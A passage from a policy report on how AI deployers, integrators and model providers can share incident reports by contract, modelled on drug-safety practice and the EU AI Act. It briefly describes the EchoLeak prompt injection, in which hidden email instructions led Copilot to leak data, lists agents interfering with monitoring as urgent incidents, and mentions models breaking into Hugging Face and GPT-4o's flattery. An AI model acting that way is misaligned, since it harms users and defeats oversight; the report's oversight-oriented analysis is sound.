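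Sidhu and colleagues recommend ranking alerts and removing duplicates so that staff aren't overwhelmed. The rules for hiding alerts should be open to audit and should never hide severe events or new kinds of failure. A contract could similarly set a wide trigger but let companies report most events as totals. But totals leave out detail. A total of 210 corrected rankings, for example, wouldn't show that ten of the callers had mentioned jaw pain. The call centre would need to keep the individual records for a while for the software firm to check if the total rose.

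The table gives an illustration with three levels of severity, each of which would have its own deadline.

| Level | Events | Emergency-call example | Form of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Urgent | Death or serious harm to which the AI may have contributed; an agent interfering with other systems or with monitoring; a successful bypass of safeguards that could cause serious harm | The woman dies after the software ranks her call as low priority | Individual report, even if incomplete |
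| 2. Significant | Minor harm; a near miss that could have caused serious harm; a new kind of failure; an error rate above the agreed limit | A dispatcher notices the jaw pain and moves the call to the top | Individual report, which can cover several similar events |
| 3. Routine | Harmless known failures within the agreed rate; failed attempts to bypass safeguards | A dispatcher corrects the ranking of a sprained ankle | Regular totals by type and version |

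The levels determine how companies inform one another, but not whether a company must report to an authority. One wrongly rejected job application might look routine to an employer, but thousands of similar rejections could infringe fundamental rights.

A contract also needs a rule for doubtful cases. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, tells government bodies in its security manual to treat an incident as serious or critical while its scope or cause is unknown. Taken literally, that rule would put almost every AI failure at level 1, since the cause is rarely clear at first. The companies could limit it to events where serious harm is plausible.

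They would then need a way to downgrade a report if the event turned out to be minor. The Commission's template for high-risk systems lets a provider close a case as a "non-reportable incident" and explain why. A similar option in a contract would reassure a cautious call centre that reporting early doesn't commit it to saying the software was at fault.

No public figures show how many reports such a contract would produce, so the first thresholds will be guesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to adjust reporting thresholds over time and replace the measures behind them if necessary. Two companies can do this more easily than a legislature. After six months, for instance, they could read a random sample of level 3 events. If several should have been at level 2, they could lower the threshold for individual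 reports. If most level 2 reports had led to no useful action, they could raise it.

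## Assigning triage, investigation and filing

After the call centre reports the woman's death, someone has to decide how urgent the report is, find out what went wrong and, if the law requires it, inform an authority. The three companies can divide these tasks by contract, but each remains responsible for its own legal duties, as in drug law.

The table is an illustration of how they might divide the work.

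| Step | Call centre (deployer) | Software firm (integrator) | Model company (model provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Leads: records what happened and sends the first report | Runs one contact point for all its customers | Forwards any complaint it receives directly |
| First triage | Decides whether to keep using the software | Leads: sets the level of urgency and looks for similar cases | Leads if a weakness may affect many products |
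| Technical investigation | Provides the recording and the dispatcher's account | Leads: reruns the call and checks its own recent changes | Tests the model and checks its own recent changes |
| Causal assessment | Obtains a medical opinion on the death | Leads: writes the assessment and records any disagreement | Gives its view of the model's part |
| Filing | Sends its own notice to the authority | Files as the system's provider | Files if it has a duty of its own |
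| Follow-up | Passes on new facts, such as an inquest's findings | Leads: updates the report and corrects the product | Explains whether it will change the model, and when |

### Why the work falls this way

The call centre should handle intake because it learns of the death first. Its staff need to know where to send the report, but not which component failed.

The software firm is better placed to triage reports, since it can search its logs for similar calls and compare reports from other cities. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard system for classifying incidents, so two companies could easily disagree about how urgent an event is unless their contract defines the levels. But the call centre must decide for itself whether to keep using the software that night, because that decision can't wait for the firm. If someone discovers a way round the model's safeguards that could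 work on many products, the model company should take over, because it can reach all the integrators.

No company can complete the technical investigation alone. Model providers generally have more expertise and resources, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, while integrators and deployers know more about how people use the product. The software firm should lead because it wrote the instructions and can see the model's inputs and outputs. But it can't inspect the model's training, and a firm with ten employees may lack the skills to test a model properly. For the most urgent events, the contract could require the model provider to supply engineers.

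The AI Act also restricts how the software firm investigates. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. The firm can test a copy of its product, but to be safe it should inform the authority before correcting the live version, even if it wants to make the correction within hours to protect other callers. This rule binds the firm but not the model company, whose next routine update could change the evidence. The contract should therefore require the model company to warn the firm before it changes or withdraws the version involved.

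Causal assessment combines a technical question with a medical one. The firm and the model company can work out why the software ranked the call as low priority. Doctors need to judge whether a correct ranking would have saved the woman, and the call centre is the most likely of the three companies to have access to them. All three have a reason to blame one another, so they could agree in advance on an outside expert to check the assessment in cases involving a death.

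### Looking for causes

Investigators can borrow a method from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It draws on aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. Although the method is for agents, much of it also suits simpler products such as the call-ranking software. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups:

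- System factors come from how developers built the product. They include training data, learning methods, system instructions and "scaffolding", the code that connects a model to its users and tools.
- Contextual factors arise where the product is in use, such as an unclear task, an unavailable tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting that show in the product's output. The label doesn't imply that an AI system thinks like a person.

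In the emergency-call case, the model may have overlooked the jaw pain or failed to connect it with a heart attack. It may have made the connection but given a low rank because the firm's instructions discouraged false emergencies. Or it may have given a high rank that the firm's code recorded wrongly. Some models produce a reasoning trace that could help investigators choose between these explanations, but the trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

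The three groups do not match the three companies. System factors include training, which the model company controls, and instructions and scaffolding, which the software firm usually controls. The companies would therefore need to note who controls each suspected cause. They should also note who could correct it, because the company that can fix a problem most easily may not have caused it.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the AI assistant reveal confidential information. Public information showed that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the private logs to find out. The framework is still a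 proposal, and one example can't establish whether two teams with the same logs would reach the same conclusion.

The software firm shouldn't assume that the model company, even with full access, will always be able to explain a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each had seemed beneficial on its own.

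### Separating model faults from integration faults

The most direct test is to rerun the call. The software firm should first compare the recording with the text that reached the model. If the speech-to-text step dropped the word "jaw", the firm can restore it and see whether the ranking changes.

If the text was accurate, the firm sends it to the same model version many times, because a model can answer identical requests differently. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators may also need the same runtime environment, including settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. The firm then repeats the test without its own instructions and tools. The model still has to be told to rank the call, so the companies could agree on a neutral request, such as "Rank the urgency of this call from one to five."

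In an illustrative example, the full product ranks the call as low priority in four of 20 runs, while the model given only the neutral request does so in one of 20. The firm's instructions or tools seem to be the cause, but a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time if the two set-ups were equally reliable. The firm therefore runs each combination 100 times.

| Set-up | Low-priority rankings in 100 runs |
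|---|---|
| Firm's instructions and tools | 18 |
| Firm's instructions, no tools | 17 |
| Neutral request, firm's tools | 5 |
| Neutral request, no tools | 4 |

A gap as large as 18 failures against 4 would now occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. A rough 95% confidence interval for the true difference is 6 to 22 percentage points. The tools make little difference, so the instructions probably account for most of the failures. But the model also failed four times with the neutral request, and a better model might have followed the firm's instructions without missing the emergency. If all four set-ups had failed about 18 times, that would suggest a fault in the model.

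Now suppose the model company has withdrawn the version that ranked the woman's call. The full product fails only three times in 100 on the new version. The update may have fixed a weakness in the model, or the firm's instructions may work better with the new version. The firm can't tell which, because it can no longer run the old version with the neutral request.

The model company might also object that the neutral request was badly worded or that one call proves little. The contract could settle the wording and the number of runs in advance, and require the companies to test a set of similar calls. Agents are harder to rerun because web pages and databases change. Investigators can replay the original tool responses, but if the agent takes a different step, they have no recorded response for it.

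### When the companies disagree

With test results like these, the call centre might believe that the software contributed to the death, while the software firm blames the dispatcher for not overriding the ranking.

The drug rule for cases from studies settles one version of this problem. It is enough for either the reporter or the company to suspect that the drug caused the harm, so the company can't drop a case merely because its own reviewer disagrees with the doctor.

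That rule concerns a reporter and a company, so two companies that share a medicine have to settle their own disagreements by contract. A company with its own duty to report cannot safely rely on the other's more reassuring view. Some of the agreements that Singer and colleagues surveyed set deadlines for exchanging even cases that the sender considers unrelated to the medicine, which lets the recipient make its own judgment.

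AI companies could adopt a similar principle and follow the most cautious assessment when deciding whether to file. If any of the three companies gave reasons to think an event met the legal test, the lead reporter would file and include the other companies' views. The report could also show how certain each view was, much as a classification system described by Sidhu and colleagues marks each suspected cause as "known" or "potential".

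If any of the three companies can require a filing, one nervous company could force the others to report almost everything. Suppose the companies see 1,000 minor events and 10 serious ones in a year. Each company wrongly judges 5% of the minor events to be serious and misses 20% of the serious ones, and their mistakes are independent. A company deciding alone would file 50 unnecessary reports and miss two serious incidents that year. If any of the three could require a filing, they would send about 143 unnecessary reports a year but miss a serious incident only about once every 12 years. In practice both differences would be smaller, because companies that read the same record tend to make some of the same mistakes.

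In this example, the companies file 93 extra reports a year to avoid missing two serious incidents. That seems worthwhile for deaths and serious injuries, especially as the company can explain its doubts in the report and ask to close the case later. The extra reports are harder to justify for property damage, where a delay rarely endangers anyone. For those events, the lead reporter could decide whether to file after recording any objection. But the contract shouldn't let one company veto another's filing, because a company with a legal duty to report must do so even if its partners disagree.

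### Choosing who files

A contract could name the integrator or the model provider as lead reporter, or have each company file its own report from a shared record.

| | Integrator files | Model provider files | Each files from a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, because it has the product's logs and hears from deployers directly | Slower, because the facts pass through two other companies | Fast, because nobody waits for a joint text |
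| Duplication | Low | Low, if integrators don't also file | High, unless the reports share a reference number |
| Consistency | One account of each incident, but integrators may describe the same model fault differently | One approach for many products | The same facts, but possibly different conclusions |
| Conflict of interest | May blame the model or the dispatcher | May play down a fault in its own model | Remains, but authorities can compare the accounts |
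| Duties it can satisfy | The integrator's, under Article 73 of the AI Act | The model provider's own, under Article 55, SB 53 or the RAISE Act | All of them, if each company files on time |
| Duties it can't satisfy | The model provider's own | The integrator's, unless the authority accepts the model provider as its agent | None, provided the deployer also sends its own notice |

A report from the integrator would be enough for many incidents, because only some model providers have their own reporting duties. The software firm could report the woman's death to the national authority and send the model company a copy.

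Having the model provider file reports works best when the same company makes both the model and the product. Otherwise, the company with the most to lose is responsible for describing the model's failure. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have little incentive to share some findings with outsiders. A model provider with thousands of integrators is also unlikely to accept the work of filing.

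If the model company has its own duty to report the death, the safest choice is for each company to file its own report from a shared record. The record should contain agreed facts, such as the time of the call and the model version, and each company should draw its own conclusions from them. If the companies had to agree on every sentence of a joint report, their lawyers could delay it or remove anything useful from it.

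Separate reports of the same incident create duplicates, which drug regulators accept to some extent. The European Medicines Agency (2017) advises companies to treat their own report as valid even when they know a doctor or patient may have reported the same reaction elsewhere. AI companies could put the same reference number in every report of an incident, so that an authority doesn't count one death as two.

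### When a company doesn't answer

Under the draft guidance, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes on the provider's duties "mutatis mutandis", or with the changes its position requires. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, expects both companies' duties to start in December 2027 for systems such as the call-ranking software.

The call centre could perform some of the provider's duties. It could file an incomplete report, since it knows when the woman called, what happened to her and which product the centre was using. It could also answer an authority's questions about its own records within the 24 hours that the European Commission proposes. If the product accepted recorded calls, the centre could play the recording through it repeatedly and count the low rankings. That would measure how often the whole product fails, but it wouldn't distinguish a fault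 in the model from one in the firm's instructions.

The call centre couldn't carry out most of the remaining duties. It could stop using the software and have dispatchers rank calls themselves, but it couldn't repair the product or warn other cities it couldn't identify. It also couldn't stop the software firm or the model company from making an update that changed the evidence. An authority might well accept a prompt report and a halt to the software's use as sufficient, but the draft doesn't specify how much a deployer must do or whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer.

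The contract could make this fallback more realistic. The software firm could give each customer two contacts who answer at night and a report form already filled in with the product's details. It could also arrange for the model company to accept urgent reports directly from call centres. The contract should state that only a reply from a person counts as an answer.

The draft provides no similar fallback for a software firm that can't get an answer from the model company. The firm must still file, and can mark the model's part in the failure as unknown. The national authority may have more success, because it can ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish an investigation without more information about the model. This power is in Article 75(3), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply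 whatever it considers relevant to the system's compliance. The software firm can also complain under Article 89(2) if it believes the model company has broken the Act. Neither provision gives the firm a right to see the information, so it would need to secure that right in its contract with the model company.

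## Setting deadlines between companies and regulators

A company assigned to file a report can meet the deadline only if it hears about the incident early enough. Legal deadlines run from day zero, the day someone first knows enough to report. Rules differ on whose knowledge counts, which determines how long each company can hold a case before passing it on.

### When the clock starts

For medicines, most countries count the reporting deadline from the day the first partner received the case. If that partner keeps the case for eight days, the next one has eight fewer days to report it. Singer and colleagues explain that Japan, by contrast, allows the count to restart when the Japanese partner receives the case.

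Suppose a Danish company learns of a serious reaction on 1 March and tells its partners on 9 March. If a partner's country has a 15-day limit that starts for everyone when the first company learns of the reaction, that partner must report by 16 March and has only a week left. A Japanese partner starts counting on 9 March and has its full reporting period.

A company whose deadline starts when any partner learns of a case will press its partners to send cases early, because their delays use up its time. A Japanese company's deadline restarts when it receives the case, so it has less reason to insist, at least for its own deadline. But if the Japanese company hears of a case first, it still has to share the case quickly, because its partner in Copenhagen doesn't get a restart. According to Singer and colleagues, the strictest national rules tend to determine the exchange deadlines for everyone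 in an agreement.

### What drug companies agree to

Singer and colleagues invited 20 member companies of TransCelerate, the drug industry consortium, to share the deadlines in their agreements. Eighteen sent details of 378 agreements in total. Each company could submit at most 30, so that no single company would dominate the results. Cases from clinical trials had deadlines in 267 of the agreements, and cases involving medicines on sale had deadlines in 326.

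The table compares the most common exchange deadlines with the usual legal limits. "Related" means someone judged that the medicine may have caused the reaction.

| Type of case | Common deadline for sending it to the partner | Usual legal limit | Time left for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, related, fatal or life-threatening | Day 4 or 5, in 79% of agreements | 7 days | 2 to 3 days |
| Trial, related, other serious | Day 8, 9 or 10, in about 70% of agreements | 15 days | 5 to 7 days |
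| Medicine on sale, serious | Anywhere from day 1 to day 30 | 15 days in the EU | From 14 days to none |
| Medicine on sale, not serious | Anywhere from day 1 to day 60 | 90 days in the EU | 30 to 89 days |

The deadlines for trial cases cluster early enough for the partner to process the case and file, as would be expected if both companies' reporting periods started at the same time. Singer and colleagues suggest that these deadlines vary less because trial rules are more uniform across countries.

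A 30-day deadline for serious cases is twice the EU's limit, but it may apply to cases that companies thought were unrelated to the medicine. The survey combined these with related cases, and unrelated cases from studies usually need no urgent report. For reports that doctors and patients volunteered, the latest common deadline was day 15 when the surveyed companies were sending cases and day 10 when they were receiving them. The survey doesn't explain the gap, but large companies may negotiate more time for themselves, as an AI model provider with standard terms probably would.

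The survey records what contracts required, not whether companies met the deadlines. It didn't cover which countries or products each agreement applied to, or how the partners defined day zero, so "day 10" may mean different things in two contracts. The published figures don't separate calendar days from business days. Five business days can span seven calendar days, the entire limit for reporting a fatal trial case. AI companies could avoid that problem by writing "calendar days" in the contract.

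They shouldn't divide the time as a typical drug trial agreement does, though. There, the first company keeps the case for more than half of the legal period, which makes sense if it enters, codes and assesses the case before passing it on. The emergency-call centre only needs to write down what happened and send it, while the software firm and the model company have to search logs and run tests. A better precedent is the drug distributor, which often gets a shorter deadline than other partners because it only supplies information to the company that reports.

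### Fitting every step into one limit

Call the legal limit *D*. If *D* runs from the first company's awareness, the companies can meet it only if

*handling time at every company + every transfer + filing time ≤ D*

A transfer ends only when someone who can act on the message reads it. The time this takes is easy to forget because an email arrives in seconds. If the call centre emails a general mailbox at six on Friday evening and the software firm opens the message at nine on Monday morning, the transfer has taken 63 hours.

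Approvals also take time. Singer and colleagues give the example of a drug company that must approve a case before its partner submits it. A model company might ask for a similar right to review the software firm's report, and a two-day review would leave two fewer days for the other steps. Singer and colleagues also mention a single repository shared by all the partners as an alternative to sending cases back and forth. This would save time by removing most of the transfers, but somebody would still have to notice each new case.

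If the deadline restarts at each company, nobody has to track the total time. A report that passes through three companies, each with ten days to forward it, can take 30 days to reach the regulator without any of them being late.

A contract that only gives each company "three days from receipt" can't guarantee that the group meets a shared deadline. Counting from day zero works better, for example by requiring the software firm to contact the model company by day 4. The contract also needs a rule for reports that arrive after their planned day, such as a duty to pass them on within 12 hours.

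### Whose awareness counts under the AI Act

The 15-day limit in Article 73(2) of the AI Act depends on when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of a serious incident. The ten-day limit for deaths and the two-day limit for the most disruptive incidents use almost the same wording. The text published by Osborne Clarke shows that the 2026 amendments did not change these provisions.

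Article 73 could be read as starting the reporting period for both companies as soon as either learns of an incident. Article 73(1) requires providers to report, so Article 73(2) may mention the deployer's awareness because it starts the provider's reporting period. This reading also fits the European Commission's stated aim of an early warning system, since a deployer couldn't postpone the deadline by being slow to tell the provider.

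Alternatively, "where applicable" may refer only to cases in which the deployer has taken over the provider's duties because it couldn't reach the provider. Each company's deadline would then run from when that company learned of the incident. Article 73(5) supports this reading. It uses the same phrase to describe who may send an incomplete first report, and a deployer would normally send one only if it had become responsible for reporting.

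The Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle whose awareness starts the reporting deadline. Its section on providers counts from the moment "the provider becomes aware", but an earlier paragraph about critical infrastructure refers to the "provider/deployer".

The second interpretation seems somewhat more likely, because under the first a software firm could break the law before anyone had told it about the incident. But the wording is open enough that companies should plan for a shared start. This adds little burden if the deployer informs the provider within 24 hours, as anticipated in the draft, because the deadlines under the two interpretations are then about a day apart. The gap is much larger if the deployer is slow or a report passes through several companies first.

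A deployer that has to take over reporting from an unresponsive provider can miss the two-day limit for some incidents. If it takes its full 24 hours to notify the provider and then waits another 24 hours for an answer, its two days have run out by the time the provider counts as unreachable. For these incidents, the deployer should prepare the official report while it waits.

The draft also doesn't define "aware". A serious incident requires at least a likely causal link, so a call centre that knows only that a woman has died may not yet be aware of one. Knowledge can also be split within an organisation, for example when a dispatcher remembers the low ranking and a manager learns of the death two days later. The contract could define its own day zero as the first date when anyone at any of the companies both knew of the harm and suspected the software. Every report should state that date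 so that each recipient can work out how much time is left.

These limits are the latest dates allowed. For a death, Article 73(4) requires a report immediately after the provider or the deployer has established a causal relationship, or "as soon as it suspects" one. A company that strongly suspects a causal link on day 3 can't safely wait until day 10.

### A timetable for the emergency call

Suppose the woman's death and the product's first sale both happen after 2 December 2027, when the rules for high-risk uses such as call ranking begin to apply. On the morning of Monday 6 March 2028 (day 0), a manager at the call centre connects the death with the software's ranking. If the deadlines share that start date, the ten-day limit for a death ends on Thursday 16 March.

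The table shows two possible runs. In the first, the companies plan around a shared start date. In the second, the clock restarts when the software firm receives the report, and the firm and the model company use the extra time. "Day 4" means four days after the manager made the connection.

| Step | Shared start | Restart on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre writes and sends its report | 1 day; finished on day 1 | 1 day; finished on day 1 |
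| Report reaches the right person at the software firm | ½ day; day 1½ | ½ day; day 1½, when the firm's ten days begin |
| Software firm checks its logs and reruns the call | 2½ days; day 4 | 3½ days; day 5 |
| Request reaches the model company's investigators | ½ day; day 4½ | ½ day; day 5½ |
| Model company tests the model | 3 days; day 7½ | 4 days; day 9½ |
| Answer reaches the software firm | ½ day; day 8 | ½ day; day 10 |
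| Software firm writes and files the report | 1 day; day 9 | 1½ days; day 11½ |

In the first run, the report reaches the authority on Wednesday 15 March, with a day to spare. In the second, it arrives on the evening of Friday 17 March. That is still within ten days of the software firm hearing about the death, but if a court decided that the ten days began when the call centre became aware of it, the firm would be a day late.

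The model company may also owe the AI Office a report, if its model is in the systemic-risk class. Under the Code of Practice, it has ten days to report from when it learns that its model was involved. With the shared-start timetable, it learns this on about day 4½, so its deadline is about day 14½. A shared start under Article 73 wouldn't change this, because the model company's duty comes from a different article. To get both reports in sooner, the software firm should tell the model company about the death as soon as it receives the call centre's report and send the technical evidence later.

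Now suppose the city bought the software through a reseller, and the call centre's contract lists only the reseller's support desk. The reseller takes two days to work out what the report is about, and its message takes half a day to reach the right person at the software firm. This adds 2½ days to the chain.

With a shared start, the software firm now files on day 11½ instead of day 9 and misses the deadline, although it worked just as fast as before. With a restart, its clock starts on day 4 and it files on day 14, the last day allowed. The authority then learns of the death four days after the shared-start deadline, yet no company has a missed deadline in its records.

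The simplest solution is for the call centre to report directly to the software firm and send the reseller a copy. This is consistent with Article 26(5), which requires a deployer to inform the provider first and the distributor afterwards. The reseller's contract should therefore give customers the software firm's emergency contact. If the reseller insists on receiving reports itself, it could agree to forward them unread within an hour.

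These times are guesses, and companies won't know their own until they test them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's briefing, advises organisations to use the delay in the high-risk rules to put governance, documentation and monitoring in place. That could include rehearsing the reporting timetable, with the call centre sending an invented report late on a Friday and the companies recording how long each step takes.

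### Reporting in stages

The software firm may report too late even when every company meets the timetable. By day 4, the firm has rerun the call and probably suspects that its product contributed to the death, but it waits four more days for the model company's answer and files on day 9. That delay is hard to reconcile with a duty to report as soon as the firm suspects a link.

Staged reporting solves most of this problem. The companies send a short first notice, add updates as they learn more and finish with a final report. Article 73(5) allows a company to send an incomplete first report where this is necessary to be on time, and the Commission's draft says that it "should". For example, if a company still can't tell after two days whether damage to critical infrastructure is irreversible, the draft advises it to send a first report anyway.

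Then only the first notice has to fit within *D*. In the emergency-call case, the call centre takes one day, the transfer half a day, the software firm's initial assessment one day and the filing half a day, so the authority hears on day 3. Even with the slow reseller, it would hear on day 5½, well inside the limit. The model company's tests can continue without delaying the report.

An early notice also brings forward the authority's deadline to respond. Under Article 73(8), the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification. If the software firm files on day 3 instead of day 9, the authority must act by day 10 instead of day 16.

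EU cybersecurity law already requires organisations to report incidents in stages. The NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy and transport, uses the same stages as the Cyber Resilience Act, from a 24-hour early warning to a final report.

Staged deadlines suit AI failures because some evidence takes a long time to produce. The software firm can find the call in its logs within an hour, but it may need days to test different combinations of instructions and tools. The model company may need weeks to trace a problem to a change in training, and a doctor's opinion on whether a faster ambulance would have saved the woman could take longer still. A single deadline would either come too soon for this work or delay facts the authority could use at once.

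The following stages are an illustration for a death.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Call centre to software firm by day 1; software firm to model company by day 2 and to the authority by day 3 | What happened, the product involved, any continuing danger and what nobody knows yet |
| Update | By day 10, then every two weeks; within 24 hours if the danger changes | Test results, the model company's answer and temporary measures |
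| Final report | Within 30 days of finding the cause; if nobody has found it by day 90, a report explaining why | Likely causes, any disagreement between the companies and the correction |

The later deadlines matter because Article 73 doesn't set a date for the complete report. If the contract didn't set one either, the software firm could file a few lines on day 3 and not follow up, and the model company would have little reason to finish its tests. The "within 24 hours" rule covers discoveries that can't wait for the next update, such as evidence that the fault also affects calls about strokes.

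Early notices will sometimes be wrong. The software firm may name the wrong model version or report a death that turns out to be unrelated to its product. It can correct these mistakes in an update, as long as the first notice distinguishes known facts from guesses. Filing on suspicion will also produce more reports, which is easier to accept for deaths than for minor events.

Even with staging, the three-day route to the authority would be too slow if the two-day limit applied. To meet that limit, the companies might allow four hours for the call centre, one hour for the transfer, 12 hours for the software firm's assessment and four hours for the filing. This totals 21 hours and leaves time for delays, but it requires people at both organisations to be available at night.

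### When an agent can repeat a failure in minutes

Some AI agents can repeat a mistake many times before even a two-day deadline passes. Suppose a shop's refund agent starts paying some customers twice after an update. At one mistake every two minutes, it will make 30 in an hour, 720 in a day and 7,200 in ten days. If 50 shops use the same agent, there will be 36,000 mistakes before the first 24-hour notice is due.

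Shortening the deadline for reporting to regulators wouldn't do much to stop an agent, because an authority can't usually switch one off within the hour. The shop using the agent can stop its own copy, and the company that built it can probably stop every copy, so the two need a way to reach each other within minutes. A day or two seems reasonable for the report to the authority.

A faster contact also doesn't help until somebody notices the problem. If the shop checks its refunds once a week, the agent could pay about 5,000 customers twice before anyone calls. An automatic limit on refunds per hour would prevent more damage than any reporting clause. The emergency contact is for failures that get past such limits or spread beyond the company that notices them.

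An illustration of an emergency clause might set these times from the first alert:

- Within 15 minutes, a person at the agent's maker confirms that they have read the alert.
- If nobody has confirmed after 15 minutes, the alert goes to a second person, and then to a senior manager.
- Within an hour, the maker decides whether to pause the agent, remove some of its permissions or return to an earlier version.
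- Within four hours, the maker tells the model company which version and tools were involved, if the model could be the cause.
- Within 24 hours, the companies start the normal reporting process.

The person who answers the alert needs the authority to act before anyone knows the cause. A 15-minute reply achieves very little if they must first find a director to approve a pause. To help them find the right agent, the alert should include the customer's account, the agent's version, the time of the first known failure and the systems the agent can reach.

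Pausing a system can be dangerous too. If the software firm switched off its call-ranking product on a busy evening, dispatchers who rely on it might respond more slowly to every call. The contract should specify a safe alternative for each product, such as ranking calls by hand or using the previous version. It should also require the maker to verify who is raising an alarm, because an attacker could otherwise use a false one to get a hospital's or a rival's system switched off.

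A ten-person firm can't spare the staff to keep someone at a desk at all times, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time employees. It could instead have staff take turns carrying a phone, or give customers a button to pause the agent themselves. A large model company can more easily provide a round-the-clock contact, but would want to limit it to integrators and a narrow set of emergencies, because thousands of deployers might otherwise use it for routine complaints.

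Some emergencies also involve organisations that have no such contract, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a case Bastians and Herbosch discuss. Hugging Face wasn't using the models as a deployer, so an emergency number in deployers' contracts could have helped it only if OpenAI had also published the number. A public number would attract more false alarms, but the victim of a runaway agent may be the first to notice it and may not know which company's agent it is.

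The clause should apply only while the harm is continuing or could soon recur. If the refund agent paid one customer twice last month and the shop has already corrected the error, the shop can send an ordinary report. The call centre should use the emergency contact even after the woman's death if the software is still ranking other people's calls that night.

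## Checking for missed reports and warning other deployers

Deadlines between companies only help if the reports arrive. The call centre may email the software firm about the woman's death and assume somebody is investigating, while the message sits unread in a former employee's mailbox. Drug companies check for lost reports through reconciliation, in which two partners periodically compare their case logs.

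### Comparing case lists

Drug partners typically compare lists that give each case's number, version and date. The call centre and the software firm could do the same every month. In this illustration, they check the reports for March:

1. They exchange lists. The call centre's list shows 14 reports sent, and the software firm's shows 12 received.
2. They match the reference numbers. Eleven appear on both lists, which leaves three on the centre's list and one on the firm's.
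3. They trace the leftovers. The firm's extra report turns out to be one of the centre's three, with two digits swapped. The other two never arrived.
4. They correct the causes. One email went to the former employee, and the firm's mail server rejected the other because the attached recording was too large. The centre sends both reports again, and the firm sets up a shared mailbox and a way to upload large files.

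A monthly check comes too late for a death, which the firm may have to report within ten days. For urgent reports, the firm should also confirm receipt within hours, and the centre should telephone if it hears nothing. The companies should exchange lists even when they have no cases, because otherwise they can't tell a month without cases from one in which reports failed to arrive.

Reconciliation finds only the reports that at least one company logged. If a dispatcher corrected a ranking and told nobody, the two lists would match but both would be incomplete. Drug companies also search other places where reactions may be mentioned, such as doctors' questions and complaints about product quality. The software firm has a better source, since its product can record every changed ranking. If the logs show that dispatchers moved 30 calls to the top of the queue in March and the centre sent only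 14 reports, at least 16 near misses went unreported.

### What drug inspectors find

Inspection reports show that the exchange of safety information between drug partners sometimes fails, but not how often. British inspectors recorded 192 major findings at 56 inspections in 2013–14, and about 8% of them concerned contracts and agreements, according to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for that year. In 2016–17, contracts were the second most common subject of minor findings.

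Later editions put safety data exchange agreements in a wider category that also covers literature searches and other ways of collecting reports. MHRA reported that this category's share of major findings rose from 7% in 2017–18 to 12% in 2018–19. The number of findings rose only from about six to about nine, which could easily be chance. The EU's figures are similarly broad. The European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) records 87 findings from ten inspections. Of these, 22 were about handling and reporting adverse reactions, including two major findings about combining reports from every source.

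An AI company can't use these figures to estimate how many reports it would lose, because one finding can cover a missing clause or hundreds of lost cases, and inspectors choose companies partly because they expect problems there. The causes of the findings are more useful. In 2016–17, MHRA found a company with weak contracts and poor oversight of the outside firms running its patient support programmes, so a large amount of safety data could have gone unreported. A year later, MHRA described a company whose previous contractor had spotted possible new risks that nobody followed up.

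Disputes can also interrupt the exchange. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024) describes a case study in which a disagreement between a drug company and its outsourcing partner could have harmed patients. The inspectors stressed the need to plan how critical safety work would continue. An AI contract could likewise require both companies to keep sending reports and warnings during a dispute over, for example, an unpaid bill.

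### One event, many copies

Companies can also receive several reports of the same event. Drug companies must send many cases to more than one authority, so some copying is normal. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues, 2022) counted about 2.5 million versions of urgent case reports at seven large companies over roughly three years. The companies had submitted them 7.6 million times, an average of about three submissions per version. At the five companies that supplied the full breakdown, about 12% of versions went to ten or more authorities.

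The copies also become different over time, because a case gains a new version when someone adds, say, a laboratory result, but not every authority's rules require every update. For cases that reached a sixth version, about 30% of recipients at the median company hadn't received all the versions. The study didn't examine what the missing versions contained, so it doesn't show whether the gaps changed any safety decision.

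Duplicate reports in separate databases waste work, and unlinked duplicates in the same database also distort the count. In the World Health Organization's global database, about 2.5% of the reports that researchers could check from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, according to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*. The share was 5% for reports of deaths and 11% for reports from journals. Duplicates are hard to find because their details often differ. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, a study of the US database, found limited agreement between duplicates even in the fields that staff need to identify a case.

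Drug companies reduce the problem by giving each case a worldwide number, which stays with the case as it moves between organisations and shows who created it. Van Stekelenborg's team used these numbers to trace where cases came from. At three companies, 13% to 28% of cases came from partners, authorities or other outside institutions, so a company that relied only on its own sources would have missed them.

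A shared incident number for the woman's death could work the same way. The first organisation to log the death would create the number, and everyone else would have to keep it. If a journalist also alerted the model company and it created a second number, the companies would link the two. They can often confirm a match using the request identifier that a model company's interface usually attaches to each exchange.

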